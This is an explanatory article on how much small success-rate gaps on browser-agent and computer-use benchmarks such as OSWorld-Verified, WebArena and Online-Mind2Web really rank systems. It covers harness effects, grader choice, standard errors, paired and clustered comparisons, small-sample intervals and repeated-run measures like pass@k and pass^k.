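# Small accuracy gaps on browser-agent benchmarks and how far they rank systems

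## What a browser agent's score is made of

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating websites. A language model receives the current page, selects an action such as a click or text to type, and repeats this with the updated page until it signals that the task is finished. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Leaderboards rank the agents by success rate, the share of tasks counted as completed. Neighbouring entries near the top of a leaderboard are often two or three percentage points apart, and sometimes much less.

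On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer work, only 0.2 points separate third place from fourth. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's results workbook as of 7 August 2026, lists Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 at 83.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Each figure comes from a single run through all the tasks. The rules in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the benchmark's official page, allow teams to use either 361 or 369 tasks, so 0.2 points is worth about 0.7 of a task. No whole number of successes out of 361 or 369 rounds to 83.6%. Partial credit may explain this, since the script that compares word-processor documents now gives scores between 0 and 1, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The workbook records a standard deviation of 0.0 for both entries only because each was run once.

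The two entries also differ in kind. Claude Opus 5 is a general model that worked through the ordinary graphical interface. Pointer Agent is software that the company Pointer built around an older model, and it could also act by writing code. Following one task from instruction to grading helps show what a gap between two such entries might reflect.

### From instruction to verdict

A task consists of one instruction, a starting state and a rule for deciding success. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), for example, includes a task to post a question to a forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC".

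The forum is a private copy of a Reddit-like site, filled with data from the real one, and a script resets it to the same initial state for each evaluation. The benchmark's designers chose that state, along with the user account the agent works from. The test runner, the infrastructure that starts the tasks, runs the systems and collects the results, has to reproduce that state, and it can fail to do so before any model has acted. In one OSWorld task, the user wants a screenshot copied to the cursor's position, and the setup script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. This works only if the word processor has finished loading. XLANG Lab traced setup failures in several tasks to dependencies like this.

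The harness is the software between the model and the site. It shows the model the page, offers it actions, manages its memory and stops it. Many papers call this a scaffold, while *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) uses "harness" for the test runner. For the forum task, the harness can present the page as a screenshot, as raw HTML, or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with the role and text of each. Each element in the tree has a number, and the model presses a button by giving that number. With a plain screenshot, it has to give a position on the screen. The harness's developer chooses the format, and that choice can affect the score a great deal. On the 934 machine-generated tasks in *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Pro completed 75.9% when it received a screenshot and the page's code, and 59.2%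 when it received the code alone.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the loop in which the model acts. At step *t* the model receives a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *I*), where *I* is the instruction, each *o* is an observation of the page and each *a* is an earlier action. The model returns an action *a*ₜ, and the browser executes it and returns the next observation *o*ₜ₊₁. In practice, the *WebVoyager* harness trims this context, keeping all of the model's earlier thoughts and actions but only the three most recent page views. A price that the model saw ten steps ago therefore stays in the context only if the model recorded it in a thought or action.

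Harnesses also differ in the actions they allow. Some let the model write code as well as click, and some let it issue several actions in one turn. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks with one action per turn and 18.2% when it could batch them.

An attempt ends when the model declares the task finished or impossible, or when it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. The evaluator sets the budget, usually with cost in mind. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The wording of the prompt also affects when the model stops. A few WebArena tasks are impossible, so Zhou and colleagues told the model to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. When they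 deleted this instruction, its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, a gain of about 22 tasks, which is similar in size to the gaps between systems on a leaderboard.

Once the model has posted its question and stopped, the evaluator has a trajectory, the record of the system's observations, reasoning and actions. A grader then decides whether the system succeeded. Here the grader is a script that finds the address of the newest post, checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", opens the post and checks that the text contains "a car in NYC". A post asking whether it is worth keeping a car in New York would fail, though a person might well accept it.

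On other benchmarks, a person or a language model (an "LLM judge") grades the attempts, and the choice of grader changes the score even when the attempts are the same. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) graded one set of attempts by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, in several ways in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Human annotators passed 61.3% of them, a judge built on GPT-4o passed 71.8%, and the same judge built on o4-mini passed 58.3%. The audits discussed later cover how often graders err.

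A browser agent's success rate on *n* tasks is (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the agent passes task *i* and 0 if it fails. Every task has the same weight, so in WebArena a forum post counts as much as planning a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums and writing the route into a code repository.

The score belongs to a system, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings. A model's name does not fully identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a name without notice, and that resellers of model access such as OpenRouter may by default serve versions with different degrees of numerical compression under a single name. They also had to repair harnesses that stopped working when OpenAI removed one parameter from its interface for two models. If nobody had noticed, the failures would have lowered those models' scores.

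### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on small gaps. Some use live websites, which are realistic but change from week to week, while the others use self-hosted copies that stay the same but are less realistic.

**WebArena** has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop-management system, a map and Wikipedia. Scripts grade the tasks, using GPT-4 to compare answers whose wording can vary. Developers sometimes change this setup. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, describes using extra prompts for each category of task and a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges for its WebArena result.

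**WebVoyager** has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable reference answer, so people or the GPT-4V model grade the results. The model is given the agent's final answer and last screenshots. Xue and colleagues consider the benchmark too easy because a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks.

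The replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The grader is either a human annotator or WebJudge, an LLM judge that agrees with human annotators about 85% of the time. The same search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks. The original comparison used different step limits, with 25 for three open-source agents and 50 for Claude Computer Use 3.7, and Operator ran in OpenAI's own remote browser.

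Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) introduced **AssistantBench**, a set of 214 questions that each take a person several minutes of browsing on the open web. A script grades the answers and gives partial credit for text that shares words with the correct answer and for numbers close to it. If the right number is 100, an answer of 50 earns 1 − log₁₀(100/50), or about 0.70. Of the 214 questions, 33 are set aside for development, and Kapoor and colleagues used only 33 questions in their leaderboard.

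**OSWorld-Verified** is the repaired July 2025 version of OSWorld, a set of virtual desktop tasks involving office programs, a browser, files and some live websites. Scripts check the final state of the machine. Eight of the 369 tasks need Google Drive and may fail to start because of a changed network address or a similar fault, so XLANG Lab accepts scores on the remaining 361 and asks teams to state which set they ran. The choice of set can matter when the gap between systems is small. A system that passes 301 of 361 tasks scores 83.4%, but on the full set it would score between 81.6% and 83.7%, depending on how many of the other eight it passed.

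**OSWorld 2.0** has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, using desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. Its graders, mostly scripts with some LLM judging, test an average of 27 checkpoints per task. They produce two scores, the share of tasks with every checkpoint satisfied and a partial score for progress. The research group Epoch AI charts the full-completion score and keeps the partial score in its data. The two scores can rank systems differently. With batched actions, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score, 49.5% against 48.9%.

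The number of tasks determines how much a single one is worth, and therefore how few of them can make up a lead.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One task, in percentage points | Tasks in a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 0.12 | 16 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 0.16 | 13 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 0.28 | 7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.33 | 6 |
| AssistantBench, test set | 181 | 0.55 | 4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 0.93 | 2 |
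| AssistantBench, development set | 33 | 3.03 | less than 1 |

### Three claims that a gap may support

People cite a lead in support of three different claims, and evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

The most modest claim is that one system beats another on these particular tasks, whether or not the tasks resemble anything else. To support it, both systems must face the same version of the tasks, with the same budget and grader. They must also run more than once, since a language model may take a different path each time. The two OSWorld-Verified entries had equal budgets of 100 steps, but each ran only once, and the runs were ten weeks apart on a benchmark that still depends partly on live websites. Only one entry in that leaderboard's top ten, Holo3-35B-A3B, has more than one run. Its two runs have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, eleven times the gap between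 Pointer Agent and Claude Opus 5.

Buyers and researchers usually want to know whether the system would also win on similar tasks that nobody has tried yet. For that purpose the benchmark is a sample, and repeating the same tasks would not make it larger. The evidence has to come from new tasks, or from an estimate of how much the gap would vary with a different selection of tasks. The number of tasks can overstate the sample's effective size, because some tasks are variants of others. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.3 variants each, and crowdworkers produced nearly half of AssistantBench by altering existing questions. Variants are not duplicates, since GPT-4 solved every variant of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. Still, they are not independent, so a formal test of a published lead has to allow for that.

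The most ambitious claim is that the leading system contains the better model. Total scores are little evidence for this unless the systems use the same harness, and they seldom have. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. The harness can make a large difference. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.5% inside Pointer Agent and 72.1% without Pointer's software. Pointer Agent's narrow lead over Claude Opus 5 while running Opus 4.7 is therefore no evidence that Opus 4.7 is the better model. It seems more likely that Pointer's software made up for an older model.

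Testing models in the same harness makes their scores easier to compare, but one harness is not enough because it may suit some models better than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for *Online Mind2Web* lists most models twice, once in a harness called SeeAct and once in Browser-Use, with a single run of each pairing. GPT-5 scored 42.33% in SeeAct and 32.00% in Browser-Use. Claude Sonnet 4's two scores, 40.00% and 36.67%, both fall between those figures, so GPT-5 ranks above it in SeeAct but below it in Browser-Use.

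## How far a success rate moves by chance

GPT-5's score of 42.33% in SeeAct is 127 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the higher of Claude Sonnet 4's scores, 40.00%, is 120. A different selection of similar tasks would have changed both scores, and a second attempt at the same tasks might have changed them too. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a measured success rate and the value it estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted the usual formulas to language-model benchmarks, and much of the later work refines or disputes its approach.

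Miller assumes that a benchmark's tasks are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks, a "super-population". Suppose a system would pass a share *p* of that pool. Its result on one randomly drawn task is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The squared distance from *p* is (1 − *p*)² in the case of a pass and *p*² in the case of a failure, so the variance of one result is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of *n* independent results add up to *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of passes by *n* to get a success rate divides this variance by *n*², and the square root gives

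standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators substitute the observed score. For GPT-5, this gives a standard error of √(0.4233 × 0.5767/300) = 0.0285, or about 2.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here is from 36.7% to 47.9%. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of evaluations.

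The gap between two scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores vary by chance. If they vary independently, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Two scores near 40% on 300 tasks each have a standard error of 2.8 points, so the standard error of their difference is 4.0 points. Two equally good systems would differ by more than 1.96 × 4.0, or 7.8 points, only about 5% of the time. GPT-5's lead of 2.3 points is well short of the roughly 8 points, or 24 tasks, that this standard requires.

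| Score | Standard error, in points | Gap needed between two independent scores at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 42.3% on 300 tasks (Online-Mind2Web) | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 83.5% on 361 tasks (OSWorld-Verified) | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 20.6% on 108 tasks (OSWorld 2.0) | 3.9 | 10.8 |

Pointer Agent and Claude Opus 5 differ by 0.2 points on OSWorld-Verified, far less than the 5.4 needed to tell them apart. Adding tasks to a benchmark helps only slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many.

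The check that readers sometimes use instead, whether the two systems' confidence intervals overlap, is too strict. Two scores near 40% on 300 tasks have overlapping intervals until they are about 11 points apart, although a gap of 8 points would be enough to distinguish them. The formula applies only to tasks that a system either passes or fails. With partial credit, as on AssistantBench, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √*n*. Miller notes that using *p*(1 − *p*) for such scores tends to give intervals that are too wide.

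### The choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt

A system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let *p*ᵢ be its chance of passing task *i*. Its score can then be high because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it, or because its attempts happened to go well. Miller separates the two. If the evaluator runs every task *K* times and averages the results,

variance of the score = (1/*n*) × [Var(*p*ᵢ) + mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*].

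Var(*p*ᵢ) is the task variance, which is large when some tasks are much harder for the system than others. The other term is the attempt variance. A single attempt at task *i* has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and averaging *K* attempts divides it by *K*. With one run, the two terms add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the simple formula already includes both kinds of variance.

Running each task more times reduces only the attempt variance. In Miller's example, the *p*ᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a task variance of 1/12 and an attempt variance of 1/6. A second run removes a third of the total variance, four runs remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. On 300 such tasks, the standard error falls from 2.9 points with one run to 2.0 with four, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.7 because the tasks stay the same.

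A claim that one system is better on these particular tasks only has to account for variance between attempts, because the tasks are fixed. A claim that it would also win on similar tasks has to account for variance from the choice of tasks as well. Neither kind of variance includes the effect of changing the harness.

The two errors can differ widely for a strong recent system. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 of them every time, two of them four times and six of them never. The formula then gives a task variance of 0.105 and an attempt variance of 0.006. For a claim about similar tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points with one run and 4.6 with five. For a claim about the same 50 tasks, it is 1.1 points with one run and 0.5 with five. These figures are rough because five attempts per task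 give only a rough estimate of each *p*ᵢ. Aggarwal and colleagues also picked the 50 tasks to mirror the full benchmark, so the larger error applies to a random set of 50 tasks, not to their subset.

Other agents are much less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools. They report how much of the variance in single attempts comes from differences between tasks. For GPT-4o with search on the hardest level, this share was 0.30, so most of the variation came from chance differences between attempts at the same task. For GPT-5, the share was 0.63 on that level and above 0.74 on the easier ones.

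They also show how to divide a fixed number of attempts, *nK*, between tasks and runs per task. Attempt variance contributes the same amount however the attempts are divided, while the contribution of task variance shrinks as *n* grows. It is therefore better to add tasks than runs until no tasks are left. If task variance is five times attempt variance, 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Most evaluators of browser agents already use every task in the benchmark, so they can reduce the standard error further only by adding runs or writing new tasks.

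Treating 300 tasks run five times as 1,500 independent tasks is a mistake. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper does this by dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the total number of attempts, though their later formula separates the two variances. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of this mistake using coding models that attempted each problem five times. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about the same problems.

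Some evaluators try to remove luck by lowering the model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, it always answers correctly where its chance was above one half and always incorrectly where it was below. The attempt variance disappears, but the task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run has the same error as before, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

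### Why comparing on the same tasks helps

The 8-point threshold assumed that the two scores moved independently. They seldom do when both systems face the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap may barely change. A paired comparison, which compares the systems task by task, takes account of this:

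Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive when the systems tend to pass the same tasks. If the two scores have equal variances and their results across tasks have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, but that is an arithmetic slip: Miller's own formula gives one half.)

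With one run per system, the calculation needs only the discordant tasks, those that one system passes and the other fails. If *A* alone passes *b* tasks and *B* alone passes *c*, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Scores of 127 and 120 out of 300 fix *b* − *c* at 7 but leave *b* + *c* open. The same lead can therefore come with very different errors:

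| Only *A* passes | Only *B* passes | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 41 | 34 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 76 | 69 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

In the bottom row, the two systems are unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. The middle row is close to a rule of thumb from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on coding, mathematics and other benchmarks, and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. If browser agents behave similarly, a lead on Online-Mind2Web needs to be nearly 6 points when each system has run once. The 2.3-point lead falls short in every row.

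Pairing barely helps when attempt variance is large, because the two systems' luck is independent. If, at the extreme, both systems have a 40% chance of passing every task, no task is harder than another and the covariance is zero. Pairing also helps little when the systems have different strengths, such as maps for one and shops for the other. If each tends to pass what the other fails, the covariance is negative, and the error of the gap is larger than the formula for independent results gives. On agent benchmarks, though, most of the variation in difficulty seems to be shared by all systems, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found by fitting a statistical model to results from nine of them.

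Pairing and repeated runs work best together. Wang calls task variance "data noise" and attempt variance "prediction noise", and finds that prediction noise, which averaging can remove, is typically the larger of the two once models are paired. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two typical models that solve half of the problems must differ by about 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging would help less with a system as consistent as GPT-6 Astra, which has little prediction noise.

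All of this requires results for each task, so a reader with only two leaderboard totals cannot calculate the paired error. On live websites, two evaluations run weeks apart may also have used slightly different tasks, which weakens the correlation that pairing relies on.

### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent, but tasks that share a template or a website are not. A system that fails one of them is more likely to fail the others, so a group of such tasks provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

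Let ρ be the correlation between a system's results on two tasks from the same group. Each task in a group of *m* is correlated with *m* − 1 others, and each of these correlations adds ρ times one task's variance. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports two very different values of ρ: 0.74 for one small model on school mathematics problems generated from shared templates, and about 0.04 for a typical system on coding tasks from the same software repository. WebArena has about 3.37 tasks per template. At a score of 40%, the simple standard error on its 812 tasks is 1.7 points. With ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.74 = 2.75, and the standard error rises by a factor of √2.75 to 2.9 points, as if WebArena had only 295 independent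 tasks. With ρ = 0.04, it rises only to 1.8 points. Neither value comes from web tasks. WebArena's ρ probably lies between them, since the variants of a template differ in more than names and numbers but still require the same kind of work.

Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so a ρ of only 0.04 between tasks on the same site would make the standard error 1.6 times as large. This correction is appropriate for a claim about how the system would do on other websites. It is not needed for a claim about new tasks on the same 15 sites, because differences between those sites would not be a source of chance.

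Evaluators can also estimate the effect directly from the results. For every pair of tasks in the same group, Miller's clustered standard error multiplies the two tasks' distances from the average score and adds the product to the variance. A pair increases the total when both tasks score above average or both score below it. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth. For a gap between two systems, the same calculation uses the difference between their scores on each task.

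This method needs many groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole repositories, on 40 coding tasks. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one. WebArena has only a handful of sites, so its own results cannot reliably show how much success varies between them. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other systems' earlier results on the same benchmark. There are enough templates to use as groups, and *WebArena Verified*, an audited version of the benchmark, reports averages over templates with 95% confidence intervals.

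### Small and nearly saturated benchmarks

The figure of 1.96 standard errors comes from the normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies as an approximation for averages over many tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

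The problem is most obvious near 0% and 100%. A system that passes 49 of 50 tasks scores 98% with a standard error of 2.0 points, so its interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. If it passes all 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the system could never fail. This matters in practice because agents now score above 90% on some task sets.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the normal interval. The Wilson interval includes every true rate *p* for which the observed score is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*, so it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After *x* passes in *n* tasks, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 49 passes out of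 50, the Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6% and the Bayesian one is 89.6% to 99.5%. Both extend well below 94.1%, the lower limit of the normal interval.

Their simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the normal interval. They also tested Bayesian versions for grouped tasks and paired comparisons, where simple replacements for the normal interval, such as Wilson's, do not apply.

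Some web-agent developers already report Wilson intervals. *WebFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training such agents, gives intervals on 90 tasks of 13.0% to 30.0% for the baseline and 43.0% to 63.5% for the trained agent. These intervals are wide, but the gap of 33 points is large enough that they don't overlap. The choice of interval matters less on larger benchmarks. For a success rate of 83.5% on 361 tasks, the normal interval is 79.7% to 87.3% and the Wilson interval is 79.3% to 87.0%. Accounting for grouped tasks could change the interval far more than switching between these two methods.

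### Whether the tasks are a sample at all

Designers write or select benchmark tasks rather than drawing them at random from a pool, and every system faces the same list. One could therefore argue that a standard error for the choice of tasks describes a random draw that never happened. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing models that screen research abstracts, argues that an evaluator with the complete set of abstracts for a review has the whole population, so "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat a benchmark as a finite population, and use sampling theory only to estimate the full score from a subset of its questions.

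The objection is correct for claims about the listed tasks. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives an extreme example. If a system always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, its score is exactly 50% every time. The usual formula would still give a standard error of 2.9 points on 300 tasks, which is spurious if the question is only how the system does on that list.

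However, buyers and researchers usually care about tasks beyond the list. Wang accepts the fixed-list view when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems. In other cases, the score is evidence of a broader ability, and the choice of questions is part of the uncertainty. Even *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends confidence intervals for judging whether one model "generally performs better than another".

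In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the listed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider range of questions like them "generalized accuracy". The two scores may be nearly equal, but generalized accuracy has a wider interval. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators therefore need to state which one an error bar describes.

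A benchmark's tasks are not a random sample. If designers balance them across sites and levels of difficulty, the score may vary less than the formula implies. If designers favour tasks that are easy to grade by script, the score may be wrong for everyday browsing, and the standard error would not measure that bias. The interval for generalized accuracy is therefore best read as uncertainty about accuracy on tasks produced in the same way as the existing ones.

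Even if the task list is treated as fixed, a small gap between single runs can still arise by chance, because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

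## Experiments that run the same agent again

Running a system twice with nothing changed shows how much its score depends on chance, which is the attempt variance described above. It also shows which tasks had different outcomes, which can't be learned from the two total scores alone.

### Scoring several attempts

The two usual measures of repeated attempts are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose a system attempts each of *n* tasks *m* times and passes task *i* on *c*ᵢ of those attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues give the formulas

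pass@k = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1/*n*) × Σ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the sum runs over all tasks. The fraction in pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. The fraction in pass@k is the share that contain only failures. When *k* is 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate averaged over the runs.

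Ten attempts at a task form 45 possible pairs. If an agent passes on 6 of the 10, both attempts succeed in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Both attempts fail in 6 pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%.

The measures can separate systems that have the same success rate. Suppose two systems both average 50%, but one always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every task. Over four attempts, the first has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 50%, while the second has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%. Pass@4 is useful to someone who can check each result and try again, but pass^4 matters more when the agent is booking a flight or paying a bill, because users don't want to repeat those tasks.

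A score from several attempts should not stand beside a score from one. On OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5 in Agent S3, a harness from the company Simular, averages 62.6% with one attempt per task. It reaches 69.9% when it makes ten attempts and picks one of them. *SaaS-Bench*, a set of 106 browser tasks in business software, has a similar effect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, found that taking the best of three attempts raised scores by roughly 8 points, while single-attempt scores of the top three models were within 0.7 points of each other. (They call this measure pass@k, but it averages the best partial scores and does not count tasks passed at least once.)

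### Ten tries at OSWorld

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 on OSWorld. The agent passed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. It therefore passed roughly 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others, and never passed about 22%.

The same team ran three systems three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% in all three runs. GPT-5 passed 57.6% on average and 45.4% in all three, and Kimi K2.5 passed 50.8% and 35.7%. The order is the same on both measures, but Kimi's gap behind GPT-5 grows from 6.8 points on average to 9.7 points on tasks passed every time.

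One obvious possible cause of differences between runs is the randomness in how a model chooses its words. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove this randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using batch-invariant inference, which keeps a model's output from depending on what other requests the server is handling. They then ran each model three times.

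| Model | Average success rate, normal → deterministic | Passed in all three runs, normal → deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |

Deterministic decoding helped two models and hurt the third, and each change in the last column was statistically significant. The runs still differed, because each model's average pass rate was 8 to 13 points higher than the share of tasks it passed in all three runs, and identical runs would have made the two figures equal. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop. A window that opens a moment late gives the model a different screenshot, and the same study found that even cosmetic changes to the screen can make an agent less reliable.

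The team then also held the strategy constant by having each model write a plan for a task once and follow it in every run. Qwen recovered nearly all of its loss, with 21.9% of tasks passed every time, and OpenCUA improved slightly to 18.8%. UI-TARS fell back to 16.9%, losing most of its gain from deterministic decoding.

Vague instructions are another possible cause of inconsistency, but clarifying them removed only a little of it, even though it made tasks easier to pass. One OSWorld task asks the agent to make Times New Roman "the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for all future ones, and the grader accepts only the latter. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include whatever the grader checked, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. The share of tasks that GPT-5 passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%,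 and its average rose almost as much, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gap between the two measures, which reflects inconsistency, shrank by less than 2 points for GPT-5 and about 3 for Claude, and grew by about 2 for Kimi.

### How far 40 unstable tasks can move a total

In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, describes five runs of GPT-5.5 on the same 106 web tasks. The company sells the harness it tested, so it has an interest in the results, although they do little to promote the product. The agent solved about 89 tasks in each run, but a different set each time. It passed 64 tasks in all five runs, 40 in some and 2 in none.

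These counts put a limit on how much the total should vary. Of the 89 passes in a typical run, 64 come from the tasks that always pass, which leaves 25 from the 40 mixed tasks. The mixed tasks therefore have an average chance of 25/40, or 62.5%. A task with chance *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of passes, and for a given average this sum is largest when every task has the same chance. The variance is then

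40 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 9.4.

Its square root is 3.1 tasks, or 2.9 percentage points. The total should thus have a standard deviation of at most about 3 points.

The limit assumes that the other 66 tasks never change, but five runs are too few to establish that. An agent with a 90% chance on a task passes it five times in a row 59% of the time. If the chance were 95% on each of the 64 "always passed" tasks, the limit would rise to 3.3 points. The mixed tasks probably differ in difficulty, which would lower the limit. Browser Use found in a separate test that LLM judges often disagree about the same finished attempt, so some of the changes may also have come from the grading.

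If the standard deviation were near the limit, small leads on these 106 tasks would mean almost nothing. Two single runs of the same system would differ by at least three tasks, or 2.8 points, more than half the time. Zunic's advice to "show best-of-N" would not solve this. If it means counting a task whenever any attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 would score 98% instead of 84%, and the score would depend on how many attempts the evaluator ran.

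### Why totals can stay still while tasks change

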